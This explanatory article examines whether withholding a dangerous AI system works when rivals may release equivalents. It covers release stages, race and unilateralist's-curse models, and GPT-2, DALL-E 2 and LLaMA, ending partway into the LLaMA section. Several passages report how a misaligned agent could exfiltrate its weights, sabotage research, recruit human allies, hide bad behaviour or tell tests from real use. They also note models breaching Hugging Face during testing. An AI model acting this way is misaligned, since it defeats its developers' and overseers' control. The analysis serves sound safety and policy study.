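# Withholding a dangerous AI system: whether it works, and what happens when others build and release it

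## What withholding an AI system means

Withholding an artificial intelligence (AI) system means declining to deploy it after training it, because tests have led its developer to conclude that it could do serious harm. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, accepted a version of this policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all sixteen. Their pledge, available in an archived copy as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary. In the extreme case, it commits them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring its risks below thresholds set beforehand.

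Deciding not to deploy an AI system is different from deciding not to develop it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treats the conditions for halting development and for halting deployment as separate parts of a company's safety policy. A company that halts development in time never has the dangerous system, while one that builds it and withholds it must keep it somewhere.

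People disagree about how much safety withholding a system provides, including the people who build these systems. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November 2026, the journalist Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies. Some staff wanted to stop releasing the strongest future models and use them only inside the company. Others wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

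### From training to published weights

Developers build and release an AI model in stages, and they can stop at any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text, images and other data through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the weights can run it. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so testing begins well before the model is finished.

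A developer that withholds a system after training it, rather than deciding not to train it, has weights that could be stolen. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a company can stop the risks from public or internal use of a model by ending that use, but ending a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. METR therefore wants AI developers to meet the kind of rule that already covers dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which requires strong security long before anyone uses the product.

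Testing has its own risks, because finding out whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). OpenAI had not yet released those models.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a system inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the few public facts about how long this stage lasts: OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and its speech generator Voice Engine for more than a year. An internal model may also run with fewer safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a released model will do). Researchers commonly experiment with "helpful-only" versions,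 which comply with every request, including harmful ones. A model that does a company's research also needs wide permissions, which may include access to large amounts of computing power, the company's code and perhaps even the training of its own successor. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, because outsiders can see very little of it.

A company can withhold a model from the public while its own engineers use it. This is still commonly called withholding, and most of the best-known cases are partial in this way. A stricter developer could also bar its staff from using the model, or impose a fixed waiting period after training during which nobody may use it to build better models. The law is also unclear about where deployment starts. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out some readings of the European Union's AI law that cover models used only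 in-house and others that don't. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

In a limited release, the developer gives the system only to chosen outside partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Citing the model's large increase in capabilities, it decided against general availability and offered the model to a small set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Partners usually reach the model over a network, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that hosting a model this way lets the developer update or shut down every running copy with little disruption if something goes wrong.

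When a developer releases a model publicly through a hosted service, anyone can use it, but the developer can still switch it off. Other developers can also collect the model's answers and use them for distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this can spread advanced capabilities even when the teacher's weights stay secret. Switching the service off later does not retrieve the answers that a rival has already collected.

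Publishing the weights is the last step. After that, the developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without being monitored.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. At the middle levels, a developer can generally widen access slowly and restrict it again later. Even a fully closed system has weights that somebody could steal once it has been trained, and a developer cannot take weights back after publishing them.

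### Misuse and misalignment

Withholding an AI system might prevent two kinds of harm, misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes them by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to do harm against the developer's intent, for example by asking it to help attack a power grid. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not intend.

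In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, so only a system that can pursue aims can be misaligned in this sense. The worry is mostly about agents, which are AI systems that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's command line so that they can work towards a goal with little supervision. A plain chatbot asked to fix a fault in a program only suggests a change, whereas an agent edits the files, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. An agent that has a subtly wrong goal, or that pursues its goal in a way nobody would have approved, can do a good deal before anyone checks.

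Withholding an AI system reduces misuse by outsiders because fewer people can give it orders, though thieves and the company's own employees could still misuse it. The number of users matters less for misalignment. METR lists what a misaligned agent could attempt while the public has no access to it: sabotaging further AI research, winning over human supporters, or exfiltrating itself by copying its weights out of the developer's control. Some of this could happen during training. Withholding the system does reduce the number of copies at work and the number of places they can reach, but they can still act inside the company, where an AI system's permissions are likely to be widest.

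The two dangers can also combine. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help get its weights out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls for a company to make separate arguments about misbehaving AI and rogue insiders when showing that its internal use is safe. For each, the company would have to ask whether the model or employee is inclined to cause harm, and whether either could do so undetected.

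Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, for hypothetical future systems that outdo people at virtually every intellectual task, work to reduce one danger can increase another. An operator with bad intentions needs a system that reliably follows instructions, so many of the techniques that make a system obedient also make it more useful for causing harm. If a company withholds a very powerful system that is perfectly aligned with the wishes of whoever runs it, the public is safe from misuse by strangers but dependent on the character of the few people who have access.

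### When withholding works

Put together, the stages and the dangers give five conditions. Withholding protects people to the extent that these hold:

- The developer recognises the danger. Nobody holds back a system that looks harmless, and tests can miss things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers often set their danger thresholds without a safety margin, and so make no allowance for tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do. Testers are also short of time and computing power, as Axios reported.
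- The system stays where the developer keeps it. No thief takes the weights, and no self-deployment occurs, which would mean the system bringing about its own use or spread against the developer's decision. The Seoul pledge mentions "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", and Shah and colleagues want to limit the number of people who can get at the weights on their own authority.
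- Internal use is itself safe, or the company forgoes it. The second option is expensive, because a strong model is worth a great deal to the company as a researcher and programmer. How companies decide on internal use is largely unknown; Ziosi and colleagues point out that far more information exists about their external releases.
- Rivals do not release an equivalent before the delay has done its work. The lead, the time between one developer's reaching a capability and the next developer's reaching it, sets a limit on how long one company's restraint can matter. Google has written this into its own rules. Its safety framework, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines, allows the company to consider whether a competitor's equally capable and less protected model is already public, in which case releasing Google's own is less likely to add much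 risk.
- Somebody uses the time gained. The developer can build better safeguards and test again. Others can prepare for the day when such systems are common: Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, before attackers have tools of the same strength. If nobody does anything of the kind, a six-month delay moves the harm by six months and leaves its size alone.

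Critics of withholding raise two objections to different conditions. The first is that other developers will soon build and release an equivalent system. This challenges the condition about rivals, and also the condition about using the time, since a short lead leaves little time to use. The objection can hold even if the first company's system stays securely locked up. It is strongest when the danger is misuse, because a criminal could use another company's equivalent model instead.

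The other objection is that an agent able to outmanoeuvre people would not stay undeployed merely because someone had decided that it should. This challenges the condition that the system stays put. The same ability could also make the danger harder for the developer to recognise, since a system that can outwit its keepers may be able to pass their tests, and it makes internal use seem the most exposed stage. The objection applies only to a misaligned system, as an aligned one would not try to get round the decision, but it applies even if the developer has no rivals.

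## The argument that others will build it anyway

A company that withholds a dangerous system cannot control what less careful rivals do with theirs. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, calls the resulting dilemma the "deployment problem". Moving fast with a powerful system might cause a global catastrophe, but moving slowly might only give somebody less cautious time to cause it.

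### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares AI developers to people racing through a minefield, where anyone who goes too fast can step on a mine and endanger all the runners. He assumes that AI able to automate most scientific and technical work will arrive this century, and that such systems could end up with dangerous goals of their own. He also expects developers to struggle to tell whether a particular system has such goals, because training that punishes bad behaviour may teach a system to hide it until nobody can stop the system. A company that withholds its system may therefore never get clear evidence that it is safe to release.

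*Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022) works through the problem with an imaginary company called Magma. A "nearcast" is Karnofsky's word for a scenario in which powerful AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Magma has good reason to think it can build such AI within a year, and it has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. In a companion piece, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky says Magma has to weigh "action risk", the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe, against "inaction risk", the chance that someone else deploys a powerful misaligned system while Magma holds back.

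In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma withholds its system as long as it can't be confident that the system is aligned. Meanwhile, it works on alignment and tightens its security, both against thieves and against the system itself. It looks for deals with rivals, even mergers, so that nobody has to hurry. It also produces what Karnofsky calls public goods, such as evidence about whether misalignment is a real danger and which methods reduce it. Magma has to share information selectively, because demonstrating what the newest systems can do might spur a careless rival to go faster. An imagined international agency tracks everyone's projects and can press governments to stop the dangerous ones.

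Once Magma has a system it trusts, Karnofsky wants it to deploy that system urgently, which he calls "defensive deployment". The trusted system could patch security holes before a dangerous one exploits them, help with alignment research, and watch for dangerous projects elsewhere. A misaligned system would also find it harder to make money or win allies in a world full of equally capable safe ones. To keep this advantage, Magma must keep building stronger systems, and each new one brings back the risk of acting.

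Defensive deployment covers only systems that their developer thinks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so it does not justify releasing a system that might well cause one. Karnofsky also considers the harder case where Magma releases a possibly catastrophic system because others are about to release something worse. He treats this as a last resort and wants a high bar for it, since a company may be "biased toward thinking the world is better off with them acting first."

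Karnofsky makes the scenario favorable to Magma by assuming that the company and the agency both mean well and trust each other. He also assumes that Magma has a lead, whereas real leads have to be measured, as with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Ever weaker developers

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gives a much bleaker version of the argument. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level, and he believes that a sufficiently powerful misaligned one would kill everyone. He argues that the chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by developers with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. In his view, if all the powerful developers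 hold back together, they only postpone the day when a weaker one goes ahead, unless progress in both chips and software stops worldwide.

Yudkowsky's numbers were guesses, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader pauses while others carry on, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a little over three halvings to draw level, which takes just over two years. A developer with a hundredth needs about four and a half years.

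These dates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of between 5 and 14 months, so the developer with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from less than a year and a half to almost four years to catch up. Carlsmith adds that algorithms would probably improve more slowly if the leaders stopped doing research, but that AI systems that do AI research could speed up the improvement.

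If Yudkowsky is right, the leader's restraint leaves only a limited time for somebody to remove the danger. He doesn't think a weak, safe system can do this. His example is a sponge, which is very safe, but building one won't stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He thinks the leader would need to carry out a "pivotal act" large enough to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned AGI, such as burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't advocate burning them, and uses the example only to show how much power a pivotal act would take. A system that powerful would itself be dangerous to run, so its developer would have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

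Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. In an online supplement to the book, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they apply the argument to a single company. They expect that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. If OpenAI did close, they argue, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or "some other company or nation" would destroy the world instead. They conclude that the world needs a globally coordinated halt, and that AI companies should get no vote on it.

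Their claim assumes that closing OpenAI wouldn't change anyone else's plans. That may be true, but a leading company that shut itself down out of fear of its own product would also give its rivals, and the governments that regulate them, striking evidence of the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release can happen even if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one member of a group can do something that affects everybody. In one of their examples, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

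In their model, each of n actors estimates the value of an action, and each estimate contains a random error. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate comes out positive. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and p is the chance that any one actor mistakes it for a good idea. All n actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5%, the chance that at least one actor releases the system is 5% for one actor, 23% for five and 40% for ten. The chance rises even though no individual actor becomes more reckless, because the decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate, and in a larger group that estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

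The same formula shows how much one developer's restraint can reduce the risk. Suppose that ten developers have the same dangerous system and one of them recognises the danger. By withholding the system, that developer lowers the chance of release from 100% to 37%, which is the chance that at least one of the other nine releases theirs.

That result holds only if the actors err independently, and AI developers probably don't. They read the same research and run similar tests, so they may well miss the same danger. If the actors were always wrong together, the chance of a release would stay at 5% however many there were. Developers also react to one another. A first release may push the rest to follow, while a well-explained refusal may make them examine their own systems more carefully.

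The simple version also gives every developer the same p. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of releasing, the chance of at least one release is 40%, but raising just one developer's chance to 50% brings the total to 68%. The simple version counts only one decision per developer, too. If five developers face the choice three times, with a 5% chance of releasing each time, the chance of at least one release is 54%. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone is acting for the common good, which leaves out the money a company can make by releasing.

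*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes could not have built a leading system, so using n = 72 in the formula would overstate the chance of release, putting it at over 97%. The right value for n is the number of developers that have the dangerous capability at a given time, which Yudkowsky argues keeps growing.

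Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. Someone who is alone in wanting to go ahead should treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting and require a stronger case before doing so. In one version of their model, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, one of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the action's value at more than 0.54, and one of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. An AI developer could apply this principle without agreement or communication if it knows roughly how many others face the same choice.

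### Racing to the Precipice

Competition gives developers a further reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

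Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so a team doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In their simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

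Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

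More surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. This is a problem for withholding, because a company that announces it has built something too dangerous to release also tells its rivals how far it has got.

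Later work weakens the result about knowledge. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers races in which a small lead makes winning more likely without guaranteeing it. Teams that learn about each other may cut corners if they find they are close, or relax if they find they are far apart. The paper finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. A later version, *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), finds that public information is less risky than private information. Whether an announcement does harm therefore depends partly on how much a company would gain by being slightly ahead.

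The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can choose to be careful, but they can't stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, but advancing the leading technology risks a disaster that permanently ends all profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

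If each firm notices immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and then want to stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. They certainly do so if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough ever to stop.

In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so a firm that withheld a finished system but went on to train a stronger one would not reduce the risk. To reduce it, the firm would have to stop development and let its rival see that it had stopped.

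Some heads of AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get.

### Replies from Grace and Carlsmith

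Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that AI development has to be an arms race at all. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other side does. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, changes the game by adding a chance that building destroys everyone. In her example, building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other if they survive. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each side 10. One side's expected results are:

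| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. With Grace's payoffs, a side should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, copy its rival if the chance is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%.

Grace says she made the numbers up, and the lower limit depends heavily on them. She notes that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If a disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the arms race exists only up to a risk of about 8%, and above that each side should hold back if the other does. Someone who thinks the risk is modest but the stakes are enormous could therefore have good reason not to build first.

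Carlsmith makes the same point with different numbers. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it rushes to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), 60% if its competitor builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is going to rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too. If the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating as long as the others cooperate too. Each side's best choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do, so a country that assumes its rival will race can bring about the race it fears.

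In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise reject the view that racing is the best policy whatever the opponent does, arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. The experiment paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid, riskier kind. Their unsafe choices reflected early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. However, each participant bore only their own risk, so the experiment does not show how people behave when one player's mistake can ruin everyone.

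These replies work only if the other side sees the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that a developer who thinks misalignment is a fantasy will go ahead whatever anyone else does and won't want a joint slowdown either. Grace answers that people can be persuaded, and that societies hold back valuable technologies more often than technologists admit. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

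Grace's examples are good evidence against the idea that people inevitably build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence that a company acting alone can stop a technology by withholding it, because the restraint in those cases came mostly from law, professional rules or widespread disapproval. AI also attracts far more investment than human cloning ever did.

Carlsmith is more doubtful about what a single company can achieve by restraining itself. In his terms, a company "burns a lead" when it uses its head start to slow down and work on safety without falling behind, which it can do only for as long as the head start lasts. It "drops out of the race" when it slows or stops even though others will overtake it. The danger from the remaining companies then continues, although the company that dropped out can still do safety research that everyone can use.

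He therefore puts more hope in restraint by many developers at once, through domestic regulation and perhaps agreements between states. He thinks a large group of countries could use controls on computing power to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He also worries that such controls could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

### Whether rivals justify going ahead

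If others will build a dangerous system anyway, one company's restraint may not be enough, but concluding that the company should release its own requires further assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe about as firmly as anyone that one company's restraint is not enough, want governments to stop everyone from building one.

One of those further assumptions is that delay is worthless. Grace criticises the habit of treating any pause that can't last forever as if it were no pause at all. Carlsmith roughly estimates the value of a pause by comparing the fall in AI risk during each year of waiting with the harm that safe superintelligence might have prevented in that year. He uses a background death rate of 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe. On those figures, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and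 1 percentage point a year. He thinks safety research could easily do this for at least a few years.

Another assumption is that a second dangerous system adds nothing to the harm done by the first. This is sometimes nearly true of misuse, since criminals can use the rival's model. But with misalignment, each system is a separate chance for something to go wrong. If two systems each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19%. Carlsmith notes that failures in different developers' systems may not coincide, and that this can make holding back the better choice even when a rival is rushing.

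A company might still argue that its system is safer than the one its rival is about to release. In Carlsmith's example, the reason to rush rests partly on one side's risk being ten percentage points lower than the other's. The company has to estimate that difference itself, with a great deal of money at stake. If two companies each believe they are the more careful one, both will rush, and each will think it has made the world safer. Even a company that really is the more careful one can often help in other ways, such as by giving its system only to people who defend computer networks.

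Wrongly withholding a system also does less harm when a company has rivals. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, one overcautious actor does little harm when an action is beneficial, because somebody else will probably take it. If a company withholds a harmless system and its rivals are only months behind, the public gets something similar a few months late. Most of the harm falls on the company, which loses revenue and perhaps its lead.

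That loss can matter to everyone else if the company was more careful than the developers that overtake it. It matters much less while the company is only using up its lead. A developer that is six months ahead can spend four months on safety work and still release first. If it waits a year, the public's safety depends on what its nearest rival decides to do.

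## GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and LLaMA: early models held back

In February 2019, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 while admitting that other researchers could build the same thing. It also restricted its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Meta restricted its language model LLaMA in 2023. Each time, someone else soon made the model, or something close to it, freely available.

### GPT-2's staged release

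OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could write a page or more of coherent prose by adding one predicted word after another, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, also called weights.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full model, saying that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published a paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model's weights, the training code or the data. OpenAI called this an experiment and wasn't sure the decision was right. Since others could reproduce the work, it claimed only that withholding would limit how many organisations did so at first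 and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

In May, OpenAI turned this into a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, with time to study each one. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe what the company and its four university partners did in the meantime. One partner, Cornell University, asked people how credible they found news stories written by different versions:

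| Release date | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full GPT-2 model was only slightly more convincing than the version before it, which made OpenAI more willing to publish it. But when researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies, it produced propaganda for each.

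OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The people it found discussing misuse of GPT-2 showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement and found no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, so the monitoring is mainly evidence about amateurs.

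OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, most of the posts it flags can be human-written if machine-written posts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts on a website come from a machine, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so more than four in five flagged posts are human-written. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

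### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet published a model of the full GPT-2's size, although one student had come close.

Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model on computers that Google lent him for free. He worked on it for about 200 hours and spent €600–800 on other computing costs. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July and invited people to talk him out of it. According to *The hacker learns to trust*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, an hour-long conversation with three OpenAI researchers didn't convince him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on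 AI safety.

Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. But he now thought that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. He had avoided the unilateralist's curse by weighing other people's doubts against his own judgement.

Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, because it performed poorly. In an addendum to his post, he compared the two models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. One LessWrong commenter called his decision purely symbolic, and the LessWrong post's author then found a comment in which Leahy agreed. But Leahy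 also wrote in the addendum that the faults looked easy to fix, and that somebody else could have saved computing power by starting from his weights.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a copy that August. They had never worked on language modelling before. *OpenGPT-2* explains how they and their colleagues adapted the code of a similar model, Grover, and rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google again provided the computing for training, worth about $50,000. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

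The students argued that OpenAI's delay depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and they had just shown that it wasn't. They also thought that publishing would help defenders, since large language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text. People were still downloading the students' dataset almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

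OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, nine months after announcing it. By then, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it kept to its staged release schedule mainly to give other developers a complete example of the process.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, looked back at it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that all the predicted misuses did happen, but mostly much later and with significantly better systems, and that they were less serious than OpenAI had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was filling the internet with low-grade writing to make money, which nobody at OpenAI had listed.

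### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI ran it as a hosted service, so users never received the weights. Access began in April 2022 with only 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people, according to a timeline from OpenAI (2022). OpenAI wanted to learn what the system could do and how people might misuse it. In May, the company started admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list.

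Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that early users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 images downloaded or shared. The company closed the accounts responsible and asked all users not to share realistic pictures of faces. These users were few and knew that OpenAI was watching, so the figure is a poor guide to what the general public would have done.

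On 22 August, about four months after the preview began, Stability AI published the code and weights of a rival image generator called Stable Diffusion. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that it ran on most recent consumer hardware. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) compared it to DALL-E, with one crucial difference: "they released the whole thing." Stability had also planned a staged release, starting with a hosted version, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after that version appeared.

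In its risk document for DALL-E 2, quoted in a press article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI warned that demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this, because impressive pictures are enough to show rivals that such a system can be built.

OpenAI began inviting a million people to use DALL-E 2 in July 2022 (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022) and dropped the waiting list in September. This expansion began before Stable Diffusion was released, so it was not simply a response to that release. OpenAI said it dropped the waiting list because it had improved its filters and its methods of detecting misuse (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022), but it still did not release the model's weights.

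People did more concrete harm with Stable Diffusion than with GPT-2. In a June 2023 letter, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that people had used Stable Diffusion to make violent and sexual images, including pornographic deepfakes of real people, mainly targeting women. Clark also saw the abuse of synthetic images rise once people had simple tools for making them, and named Stable Diffusion as one.

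Neither source gives the number of images, so they show the kind of harm but not its scale. The senators also listed misuse of OpenAI's closed chatbot ChatGPT, including malware, fraud and obscene content involving children, so keeping a model on the company's own servers does not always prevent misuse. But OpenAI can still change its filters or close an account, while Stability AI cannot recall the weights it published in 2022.

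### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply for the weights, and promised to consider each request individually. The licence banned commercial use. Meta wanted outsiders who lacked the computing power to train a strong language model to be able to study one, and said the restrictions were partly meant to prevent misuse.

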